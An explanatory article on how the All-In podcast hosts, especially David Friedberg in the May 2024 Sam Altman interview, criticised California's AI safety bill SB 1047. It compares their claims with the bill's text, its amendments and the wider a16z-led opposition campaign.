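# The All-In Podcast hosts' opposition to California's AI safety bill SB 1047

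## What SB 1047 required and who the All-In hosts are

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was a leading opponent. The four investors who host the All-In podcast, which has a large audience, also criticised California's AI proposals that year.

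### The podcast and its hosts

All-In is a podcast that began in March 2020, and its four hosts discuss business, markets, technology and politics. Jason Calacanis is an entrepreneur and angel investor who backs companies at their earliest stage. Chamath Palihapitiya founded and runs Social Capital, which has invested in health, financial technology and education. David Sacks, a former PayPal executive, is a general partner at the venture firm Craft Ventures. David Friedberg founded and runs The Production Board, a holding company for businesses in food, agriculture and the life sciences. These firms fund companies and do not train frontier models themselves, so the bill would have affected them mainly through the companies they back.

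The show also has political influence. In June 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly, Sacks hosted a San Francisco fundraiser that raised about $12 million for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. He later became a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In July 2025, the podcast co-hosted the Washington event where Trump gave the first major AI address of his second term.

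### How the bill moved through the legislature

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, lists three advocacy groups as co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), shows ten amended versions between the introduction and the final text.

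The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed a much-amended version on 28 August by a recorded vote of 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. (Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave the Assembly count as 49 to 15.) Most of the amendments after May eased the bill's requirements, but the number of senators voting against it rose from one to nine. In his veto, Newsom objected mainly that the bill sorted models by size and ignored how risky their uses were.

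### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set two conditions for a "covered model". Its training had to use more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), and the computing power for that training had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably estimated by the developer. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could change the operations threshold but not the cost threshold, apart from an annual adjustment for inflation. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that anyone below the $100 million threshold could ignore nearly all of the law, and that only another law could change that.

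Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, is often done by someone other than the original developer. Under the bill's final text, a fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever paid for that fine-tuning became the new model's developer and took on all of a developer's duties under the bill.

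The bill covered open-weight models on the same terms as closed ones. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model, which the hosts usually call "open source". Some of the bill's duties were harder to meet for a developer that had released its weights, because it could no longer control what others did with them.

### What a developer had to do

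The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", a term the legislature defined narrowly. It covered the following, where a covered model caused the harm or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon resulting in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
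- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a larger software system to which the model had not materially contributed. Deepfakes, biased hiring tools and most everyday misuse therefore fell outside it.

Before training started, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse. It also had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a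 redacted copy and let the Attorney General see the full one on request.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. It then had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

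Other duties continued for as long as the model was in use. The developer had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance each year and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it. From 1 January 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit. In June, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* analysis had proposed starting the audits in 2028, so this requirement became stricter over the summer.

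Under the bill's whistleblower section, developers could not stop employees, contractors or unpaid safety advisers from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. This protection was broader than the rest of the bill, applying even when the dangerous model was too small to be a covered model. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send the person who complained a monthly update.

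SB 1047 also required companies renting out very large computing clusters to establish who a customer was, and whether they intended to train a covered model, when the customer bought enough computing power to train one.

The Attorney General would enforce the bill by suing. The largest fines would apply to violations from 2026 onward that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would be about $10 million and $30 million. A company that wrote a poor protocol without causing harm or imminent danger would not face these fines, but the Attorney General could still ask a court to order it to comply. Courts could also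 award damages, including punitive damages.

### What changed between May and August

The hosts' main discussion of California's proposals was in May 2024, three months before the legislature settled the final wording. The bill was broader in the spring, so it would be unfair to judge their remarks against the August text alone.

The bill's current version in early May was the one amended on 30 April. The left-hand column below lists terms found both in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as amended on 16 April and in the older wording of the version amended on 5 June, which shows deletions alongside additions. These terms were almost certainly in the 30 April version too.

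| | In force in May 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | More than 10^26 operations, *or* enough computing power to expect performance similar to a 2024 model of that size; no minimum cost | More than 10^26 operations *and* a computing cost above $100 million |
| Standard of care | Protocol must give "reasonable assurance" against hazardous capabilities or the critical harms they could cause | Developer must take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
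| Perjury | Senior officer certifies compliance each year under penalty of perjury | Senior officer signs a yearly statement of compliance; no perjury clause |
| Frontier Model Division | New state office reviews certifications, issues guidance and advises the Attorney General | No such office; filings go to the Attorney General, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models approves regulations and guidance |
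| Fine-tuned models | A modified copy counts as a derivative of the original, however much extra training it has had | Fine-tuning creates a new covered model at 3×10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million |

The coverage test probably matters most for the argument about small companies. Training methods improve, so a given level of performance takes less computing power each year. Under the spring wording, the bill might eventually have covered a start-up that matched a 2024 frontier model on a modest budget. Warnings in May that the bill could reach small developers therefore had a basis in its text, until the legislature ruled out that possibility on 5 June by adding a $100 million floor.

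The spring version of the bill included a limited duty exemption, which let a developer avoid most of the duties by determining that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, meaning the ability to enable one of the critical harms. The Assembly privacy committee's June amendments removed the exemption. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the removal a loss that made the bill more costly without making anyone safer.

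The change in the standard of care from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" has legal consequences, though it looks small. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence cases. The sponsors' summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, describes it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says that "reasonable assurance" probably demanded more of developers, but that courts have hundreds of years of precedent for reasonable care. On that reading, the amendment traded some rigour for predictability, which seems right.

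The perjury clause drew some of the most heated criticism. Some critics claimed that a mistake in a safety filing could send a developer to jail, according to Brookings. That was exaggerated even under the spring text, because perjury means knowingly swearing to something false. The spring text also protected a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith, provided it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied. The August amendments left only civil penalties for false statements to the authorities, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* noted that the statements that replaced the sworn certifications carry less legal weight.

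The August figures for fine-tuned models replaced a rule in the June text, which counted a fine-tuned model as independent of the original once the extra training exceeded 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Outsiders often do not know how much computing power that was, so the June text also required the original developer to give them enough information to work it out. The fixed figures were simpler, but the final definition of a "covered model derivative," read literally, includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out cheap modifications. This looks like a drafting slip, because elsewhere the bill required developers to test for the risks of later modification, expressly including fine-tuning.

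Amendments also narrowed the shutdown duty, which mattered to developers of open-weight models. The April wording covered all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person", without making clear whose computers it meant. The June text tied the duty to the original developer and to operators of computing clusters. The final text limited the developer's duty to copies the developer controlled, so a company that had published its weights did not have to be able to shut down copies controlled by others.

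### Neither version required pre-approval

Neither the May nor the August version of SB 1047 required pre-approval, in which a government body must clear a model before its release.

Under the spring text, the developer decided whether its own model qualified for the exemption, then told the Frontier Model Division and explained why. *SB 1047*, as introduced in February, already had the division review annual certification reports and publish summaries of them. The June text's list of duties added guidance, incident reports, advice to the Attorney General and an optional scheme for accrediting outside certifiers, but it included no power to license a model or delay its release. Under the final text, the first statement of compliance was due up to 30 days after a model's release, so a company could release a model before the state had received any statement about it.

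The bill did have features that a critic might reasonably have worried about. Developers had to do a good deal of work before training, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In the spring version, they also had to implement all applicable guidance from the Frontier Model Division, and their protocols had to meet any further criteria it set. This could have given the division considerable influence over releases without a formal veto. The final text required developers only to "consider" official guidance. Under either version, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to block a dangerous release but would have had to prove a violation, whereas under pre-approval a developer has to wait for permission even when nobody objects.

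## The May 2024 interview with Sam Altman: government audits of AI models

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was the guest on the All-In episode of 10 May 2024. The hosts interviewed him for just over an hour and spent nearly eight minutes on regulation, from about 42:00 to 50:00. This is their main recorded discussion of California's AI proposals, though nobody mentions SB 1047 by name.

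The bill was then with the Senate Appropriations Committee. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), the committee voted 7 to 0 on 6 May to put it on the suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state a significant amount. On the day of the broadcast, the committee scheduled it for a hearing on 16 May. The full Senate passed it on 21 May.

### Altman's view of state rules

Palihapitiya began by asking what people mean when they talk about regulating AI. Another host, apparently Friedberg, also asked Altman to comment on California's new proposals. Altman replied that most of the ones he had seen concerned him, and that he had a general fear of the states "all doing this themselves". He did not mention a particular bill or provision, so it is hard to tell what he objected to besides states acting on their own.

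He added that people who want to regulate AI want incompatible things, such as banning it, forbidding open source or requiring open source. Altman himself wanted an international agency to oversee the most powerful systems, as governments do for nuclear weapons. He expected AI to become capable of significant global harm in the "not super distant future", though he said he might be wrong. The agency would make sure that such systems had undergone reasonable safety testing, for example to check that they would not escape human control or repeatedly improve themselves.

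An international body suits a danger that crosses borders, but none with these powers existed. Governments usually take years to agree on one, whereas California could have had a law in force by 2025. Someone who shared Altman's view of the danger and thought it might be close would have had a reason to accept a state law as a stopgap. The hosts did not press him on this.

### Regulatory capture and the cost threshold

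Calacanis then put to Altman the common criticism that OpenAI had the money to lobby and had been very involved with politicians, while start-ups could not afford to lobby. According to this argument, the result would be regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules to protect themselves from smaller rivals. Calacanis credited the argument to the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who had given a talk about it the year before.

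The hosts had already made this argument about Altman in May 2023, after he told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. When they discussed his testimony on the show, they raised the concern that licensing would favour OpenAI over its smaller competitors.

A year later, Altman answered that he would be fine with rules that applied only to models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion or $100 billion, and that he did not think such rules would burden start-ups. Calacanis called the idea interesting and compared it to nuclear inspection, which applies only to the few who have the raw material for a bomb.

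SB 1047 gained its $100 million threshold, which the law firm Orrick (2024) described in July, only after the broadcast. The threshold applied to the cost of the computing used to train one model, while Altman was talking about the price of the machines, so his figures, though 100 to 1,000 times higher, are not directly comparable. If a company spreads the price of a $10 billion cluster over four years and uses the whole cluster for three months to train a model, the training accounts for a sixteenth of that price, or about $625 million. On this rough estimate, Altman's lower figure was equivalent to about six times the bill's threshold and his higher figure to about sixty times. Electricity and a cloud provider's profit margin would widen the gap somewhat.

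Either threshold would have exempted nearly every start-up. Altman's would also have exempted OpenAI for a while, because probably no company had trained a model on a $10 billion cluster by May 2024.

The capture argument is a weak objection to SB 1047. It depends on a large firm wanting the rules, but Altman had just expressed concern about California's proposals, and OpenAI came out against the bill in August. A narrower version is stronger, because a safety protocol and a testing programme cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and the spring wording might eventually have covered small companies. But that objection is about compliance costs, and it holds whether or not a large firm shaped the rules.

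Altman also said he would be "super nervous" about regulators overreaching. He thought governments could get this wrong by doing "even a little too much" or by doing too little.

### Friedberg's claim about audits and approval

The strongest criticism of California's proposals came next, at 45:08. The speaker told Altman that laws are supposed to protect people, but legislators were now writing laws that would let the government audit companies' code and trade secrets to an unprecedented degree. He said that California's proposed legislation, and some federal proposals, basically required the government to audit a model's software and review its parameters and weights, and then "you need their checkmark in order to deploy it". He attributed this to fear, saying that people who struggle to understand the technology want to control it and see a right to audit models before release as the only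 way to do so.

The speaker was almost certainly Friedberg. All-In's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman* numbers the speakers instead of naming them. The number attached to this claim is also attached to the replies when Calacanis later calls on Friedberg by name, for instance to ask for his impressions of the interview and, because he used to work at Google, about the company's news. Automatic labels can be wrong for short remarks, such as the five-second question about California, but this claim runs for about a minute.

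Friedberg was the only host to attack the legislation in this segment. Calacanis presented regulatory capture as a criticism for Altman to answer, and Palihapitiya asked questions. When Calacanis offered Sacks a turn, Sacks passed it to Palihapitiya and said almost nothing else about regulation. None of the hosts returned to the subject in their recap after Altman left.

Friedberg probably had SB 1047 in mind, because it was the prominent California AI bill that spring about whether a powerful model was safe to train and release. Others dealt with matters such as labelling AI-generated content, disclosing training data and assessing automated decisions. But this is an inference, and he and Altman spoke loosely enough that they may have meant several proposals at once.

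#### What was wrong

If he meant SB 1047, his central claim was wrong, because the bill did not have the government audit models or approve them before release.

The versions before and after the 30 April text are the same on this point. Under the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), as amended on 8 April, the developer itself decided whether it could make a "positive safety determination". A later April text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed this the "limited duty exemption". The developer still made this decision in the version that the Senate passed on 21 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

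The 8 April text did mention audits, which may have caused some of the confusion. It required developers to make sure they followed their own safety protocols, including by "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate". The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill as introduced in February, contained the same words. The developer would run these audits, or hire someone to run them, to check whether staff had followed the protocol. A California Assembly committee proposed compulsory outside audits only in June, after the broadcast.

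#### What was partly right

Friedberg had a better case on trade secrets. Under the 8 April text, a developer that had not made a positive safety determination had to give the state's proposed Frontier Model Division a copy of its safety protocol, and an updated copy within ten business days of any change. A developer that made the determination after training had to send the division its testing methods and results. A company could reasonably consider much of this confidential. The Attorney General might also have obtained code or weights as evidence in a lawsuit, but that could happen to any company the state sues.

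He was also right that the law could stop a release, if the model posed an unreasonable risk. The spring bill was stricter than he described in one respect, because such a risk also barred the developer from starting to train the model. But the developer judged the risk itself, and when it cleared a model after training, it could submit its certification and test results up to 30 days after release.

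His remark that such audits were unprecedented is hard to defend outside the software industry. Drug regulators, for example, routinely review confidential manufacturing data before approving a product.

#### What may refer to federal proposals

Friedberg's description fits some federal proposals much better. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would require developers of advanced models to get a licence from an independent body, which could audit applicants. In April 2024, less than a month before the broadcast, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed requiring developers of frontier models to get a licence before release. Both proposals were outlines rather than bills, and Friedberg did not mention either of them.

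A second transcript, All-In's *In conversation with Sam Altman*, gives some support to this reading. It has "the federal government" auditing the model, where the other transcript has only "the government". Both transcripts are rough, so the wording needs checking against the recording. A California law could not order a federal agency to audit anyone, so if Friedberg did say "federal", he was probably conflating the state and federal proposals.

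Friedberg was not alone in getting the bill wrong. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, called it "all too often misunderstood" when he introduced the show's *Emergency Pod*, a discussion with the policy researcher Dean Ball and a lawyer for one of the bill's co-sponsors. But Altman, who had followed the California proposals closely enough to be worried about them, did not correct Friedberg. Instead, he complained about policies under which officials would audit all of a company's source code and "look at all of your weights one by one". Frontier models have many billions of weights, and an inspector would learn almost nothing from reading them individually. SB 1047 did not require this, but a listener could easily have concluded that California was planning it.

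### Whether the law would be out of date within a year

Friedberg next objected that the drafts would not make sense in 12 months. Altman agreed. He thought even world experts could not write rules that would still be right 12 or 24 months later, which was why he had pushed for an agency instead of detailed requirements in law. Friedberg added that the problem would get worse if companies retrained their models all the time. Altman had told him earlier in the interview that OpenAI might keep training one model instead of releasing a series of separate ones.

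The objection has some force against SB 1047, mainly because better training methods would gradually make its fixed threshold of 10^26 operations out of date. The spring text's performance test addressed this, but it might eventually have covered start-ups, and a threshold that adjusts for progress is harder for a small company to plan around than a fixed one.

The bill left most of the technical detail to developers, though. They would write their own protocols and tests, review the protocols every year and take account of industry practice and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal standards agency) and the Frontier Model Division. This is fairly close to what Altman said he wanted, except that the agency would have been a state one. The threshold also lasted longer than Friedberg expected. California used 10^26 operations again in SB 53, which Newsom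 signed 16 months after the broadcast.

Continuous retraining is the more serious problem. The bill tied its duties to particular moments, such as the start of training and the first release, so it is less clear when a company that never stops training a model has to test it again. The spring text did require developers to re-evaluate their safeguards periodically, but "periodically" is vague.

This argument is also in tension with the one about regulatory capture, though nobody on the show pointed this out. An agency that can keep changing its rules gives companies a permanent reason to lobby it, and the largest companies can afford to lobby the longest. A number written into a statute is cruder, but harder for companies to change once the law has passed. Anyone who worries about both problems has to decide which is worse.

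### Testing what a model does

Altman then compared AI models to aircraft. He said an aeroplane goes through a set of safety tests before it is certified, which is different from reading all of a company's code. Friedberg described this as reviewing a model's output rather than its insides. Altman said this was the kind of safety testing that made sense to him.

They agreed here, but aircraft certification is an odd example for Friedberg to accept, since he had just complained about needing the government's permission to release a model. He did not challenge the comparison. In the United States, an airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. The agency also examines design data and evidence of how the manufacturer developed the flight software, rather than relying on output tests alone.

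SB 1047 was closer to what the two men said they wanted. It relied on tests of what a model could do, including after outside experts had fine-tuned it to bring out dangerous abilities. Unlike aircraft certification, it did not make developers wait for a certificate, which is presumably the part Friedberg would have liked least.

Friedberg then asked how the industry could get governments to adopt output testing. He feared that restricting the technology would bring on something "almost like a dark ages type of era". Palihapitiya asked whether Meta had found the right solution by leaving its Llama models fairly unrestricted and supplying a separate safety filter, Llama Guard.

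Altman did not take a position on Llama Guard. He said that some things would go wrong with current models, but that he had no catastrophic worries about a model at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He said there were many safe ways to release one. He wanted international safety tests for models that might be able to improve themselves repeatedly, or to design and deploy a biological weapon on their own. He was concerned with whether a model was technically capable of these things, even if nobody intended to use it that way.

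Altman's reasoning was close to that of Wiener's bill. Under the spring version, whether a model had a hazardous capability also depended on what someone could use it to do, regardless of what its developer intended. Altman wanted an international body to oversee the testing, and he would probably have set the threshold higher. But he and Wiener were worried about much the same kind of model, while the only danger Friedberg described in this exchange was regulation.

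## How the hosts' case compared with the campaign by a16z and other opponents

Most of the organised opposition to SB 1047 came after the Altman interview and relied on different arguments from Friedberg's. Opponents mainly argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing open-weight models and that start-ups would bear its costs. Some also warned that developers could go to prison. The hosts had mentioned open-weight models and start-ups only briefly in May, and no dated statement about the bill by any of them has surfaced from the three months of the campaign.

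### The campaign from June to August 2024

On 6 June, four weeks after the Altman interview, a16z released a podcast episode about the bill with Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm. In their episode notes, *California's Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Midha and Harris asked listeners to read the bill and spread the word. In an edited transcript published on 19 June, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Midha told Californians that calling their Assembly members was the most effective way to stop the bill.

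Two days later, Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had opposed the bill in a letter from founders. More than 140 founders signed it, according to both Politico and Geek News Central's *Little Tech brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Politico reported that about half of the young companies Y Combinator supports work on AI. Y Combinator's head of public policy, Luther Lowe, said the letter had come together in under 48 hours and represented "Little Tech".

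Wiener answered a16z and Y Combinator on 1 July in a letter that appears on the pro-bill site Safe Secure AI as *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). By then the critics included the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). Not all critics objected to the bill's aims. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told Goldman he agreed with making developers more accountable but said the bill overlooked models built by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers.

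On 2 August, a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent Wiener the firm's 14-page reply (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Pirate Wires (2024) reported that op-eds, white papers and more letters followed over the next several days. In one of the letters, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California, noting that Meta had withheld some models from Europe. Meta's dispute there was mainly about data protection, so it is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a safety-testing law.

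OpenAI joined the opponents on 21 August with a letter asking for federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws". Altman had said something similar on All-In in May. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to This Week in Startups' *Everyone hates California’s AI bill* (2024). The blog post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* makes the same complaint about the four-page letter. OpenAI objected to a state making the rules at all, so no amendment to the bill could have met its objection.

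### Open-weight models and the shutdown duty

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or switch them off, even if someone removes the safeguards. If the law still holds the company responsible for those copies, its safest course is not to publish. The start-ups and academics who build on free weights would then have to pay for a closed model or train their own, which few could afford.

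Midha argued that the current wave of AI would not exist without this kind of sharing. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI built on it. Companies such as Meta and Mistral now release model weights, which lets start-ups benefit from those companies' investment.

Wiener replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control, and that the June amendments had made this "crystal clear". In Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), a podcast interview released on 5 August, he added that responsibility for a model passes to anyone else who fine-tunes it significantly. He also cited a seat for the open-source community on the proposed oversight board.

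Ramaswamy disputed Wiener's reading of the text. He said the words about the developer's control applied to modified copies but not to the covered model itself, so an unmodified copy on a stranger's computer still seemed to fall under the shutdown requirement. He was probably right about the wording, though not about Wiener's intention, and the final text fixed the problem. His claim that a shutdown mechanism would act as a back door for hackers is less convincing, because a company can stop a model on its own servers without building anything into the weights.

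The amendment settled only part of the argument, because developers still had to take reasonable care before release, including by considering how others might modify the model. If testing showed that cheap fine-tuning would turn a covered model into a serious aid to bioweapons work, and no safeguard could prevent it, the developer could not publish the weights. It might still be able to offer the model through its own servers, where it could monitor users. The bill was therefore harder on open-weight developers than on closed ones once their models became dangerous.

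Wiener accepted this, telling Frazier that he supported open source but did not want to exempt it because open models can also cause harm. Whether that is a flaw depends on how likely a harmful open model is and how much publishing it would help defenders. For models that pose no such risk, the duty amounts to testing and paperwork, which is far from a ban.

None of the hosts had made the shutdown argument in May. Palihapitiya came closest when he asked Altman about Meta's fairly unrestricted Llama models, but he did not connect the question to the bill.

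### Whether the bill would come to cover start-ups

Opponents argued that the bill would come to cover small companies as technology advanced, and that these companies would struggle to pay for compliance. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that opponents emphasised the cost of testing, while Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers.

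Midha said better algorithms would soon bring small developers under the bill. This was a fair criticism of the spring text's performance test, but the final text exempted models that needed fewer than 10^26 operations.

Ramaswamy instead cited falling hardware costs, calling it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many start-ups. But if an ordinary start-up could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, the training would cost less than the bill's $100 million threshold.

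He was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the August amendments added one of $10 million. But he also counted three existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, as above the fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations. He was using the totals for training those models from scratch, whereas the threshold applied only to operations used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. Meta had used about 3.8×10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the bill would not have covered it.

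#### An example: fine-tuning a large open-weight model

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, and a start-up fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of legal documents. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The costs below assume a chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, both roughly realistic for 2024.

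| | Tokens | Operations | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 40 trillion | 1.2×10^26 | $250 million |
| The start-up's fine-tuning | 2 billion | 6×10^21 | $12,500 |
| Fine-tuning at the operations threshold | 10 trillion | 3×10^25 | $62.5 million |

The original model is covered. The start-up's fine-tuning uses 1/5,000 of the operations threshold and costs 1/800 of the $10 million threshold, so under the final text the start-up does not become a developer or take on a developer's duties. To become one at these prices, it would have to spend over $60 million on fine-tuning. If computing became ten times cheaper, fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations would cost about $6 million and would be exempt because it fell below the cost threshold.

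The start-up could still lose out if the larger company decided not to publish its weights, but that loss would come from the open-weight problem and would not add to the start-up's own legal bills.

#### Start-ups that spend $100 million

The best version of the argument concerns start-ups that train very large models themselves. In *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, Sriram Krishnan, who was at a16z and opposed the bill, asked why founders should care about a law aimed at a few big companies. Martin Casado, who led much of a16z's campaign, said he worked with several private companies planning training runs of $100 million. He admitted that his view was biased and that people might not call such companies start-ups.

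Casado also said it was unclear how to count the $100 million. He imagined a company that had raised $130 million, spent 80 percent of it on chips and worked on one model for five years. Its chip spending would come to $104 million, just above the threshold if every run counts. Midha had asked whether salaries and data counted too. They did not, because the bill counted only computing power at average cloud prices, but it was less clear about abandoned runs and repeated rounds of training.

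Wiener replied that only large labs spent this much on a model, and that they had already promised to test their models for safety. He also noted that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size. Compliance would have cost a company like Casado's some money, especially for lawyers and yearly audits. But a company that can spend $100 million on computing can probably afford to test the resulting model, and the bill's burden seems modest next to the harms at issue.

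In May, Calacanis called Altman's idea of a very high cost threshold interesting, whereas Midha said the $100 million threshold had "the same fundamental flaws" as the operations threshold. Midha wanted lawmakers to target people who misuse models and leave developers alone. Friedberg's position was also milder than a16z's in one respect, since he seemed open to testing a model's outputs.

Wiener told Frazier that misuse should be illegal as well, but that some people who wanted to regulate only the uses of AI were also opposing bills that did so.

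### The dispute over prison

The founders claimed in their letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Midha likewise said that no rational founder would "risk jail time" to advance the technology.

Wiener called the claim in the founders' letter "categorically false", because an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury. He pointed out that the same rule applies to driving licence applications and tax returns. A month later he told Frazier that some people at a16z were still telling developers the bill would send them to prison, which he called "absolutely false".

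By then, Ramaswamy had made a narrower argument. He conceded that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct", but said the bill would make officers swear to uncertain judgements, such as the size of the harms a model might cause. He argued that officers might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote disaster, so lawyers would list every conceivable risk, making the statements less useful.

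The first half of this argument is weak because a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer knowingly lied, and leaving out a risk the officer honestly considers remote is not a lie. The second half is plausible, judging by companies' lists of risk factors. Neither half supports the claim in the founders' letter about failing to anticipate misuse.

Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, also asked Wiener to remove the references to perjury and criminal penalties, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The mid-August amendments removed them, so any later warnings of prison described a penalty no longer in the bill. *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047* quotes the press release about the amendments, which accused opponents of having misrepresented the clause.

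Friedberg had not made this claim in May. He had wrongly said that the government would audit models before approving them, and a similar claim appeared in the campaign. Casado told Krishnan in late August that "a state entity somewhere" would audit large models, although the bill called for private auditors. Casado did not say that developers would need the state's approval. Wiener had written on 1 July that they would not need permission or a licence to train or release a model.

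### What the hosts said during the campaign

No statement about SB 1047 dated between June and August 2024 has surfaced from Sacks, Palihapitiya, Friedberg or Calacanis on All-In, on X or on Calacanis's other show, This Week in Startups. The hosts talk and post a great deal, so one of them may well have mentioned the bill in passing, but there is nothing comparable to a16z's letters and podcasts.

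The newsletter of Calacanis's show, This Week in Startups, covered OpenAI's opposition around 22 August under the headline "Everyone hates California's AI bill". The headline was wrong, since the bill had prominent supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The item was a short news summary that included Wiener's reply. Its writer refers to Calacanis in the third person, so it is poor evidence of what he thought. The topics listed for that day's episode, *AI on the blockchain, Waymo's rise, and the truth about tech layoffs* (2024), do not include the bill. The show discussed the bill on 1 October, after the veto, in *The AI Supercycle, California's AI Safety Bill Vetoed* (2024).

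### Shared interests and the question of coordination

The hosts and a16z had similar financial interests. Ramaswamy wrote that a16z managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, and the hosts also make their money by investing in young companies. Investors in that position may independently reach the same view of a regulation and sincerely believe it.

There is no evidence that the hosts coordinated with a16z. Friedberg spoke four weeks before a16z's podcast and made a different argument. He could have picked up his view of the bill elsewhere. For example, *Bloomers 5 SB 1047 support update*, which an opponent of the bill wrote for the blog From the New World shortly before 10 July, mentions an attack on the bill that the blog had published two months earlier.

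The links among the campaigners are better documented. *Lies and deception*, a critical account of a16z's campaign, describes how Representative Nancy Pelosi cited Li and a group of House members when opposing the bill, and how OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, notes that a16z had invested in Li's start-up and that her Fortune op-ed did not mention this. Li should have disclosed the investment, but neither it nor the citations show that a16z directed what she or the politicians wrote.

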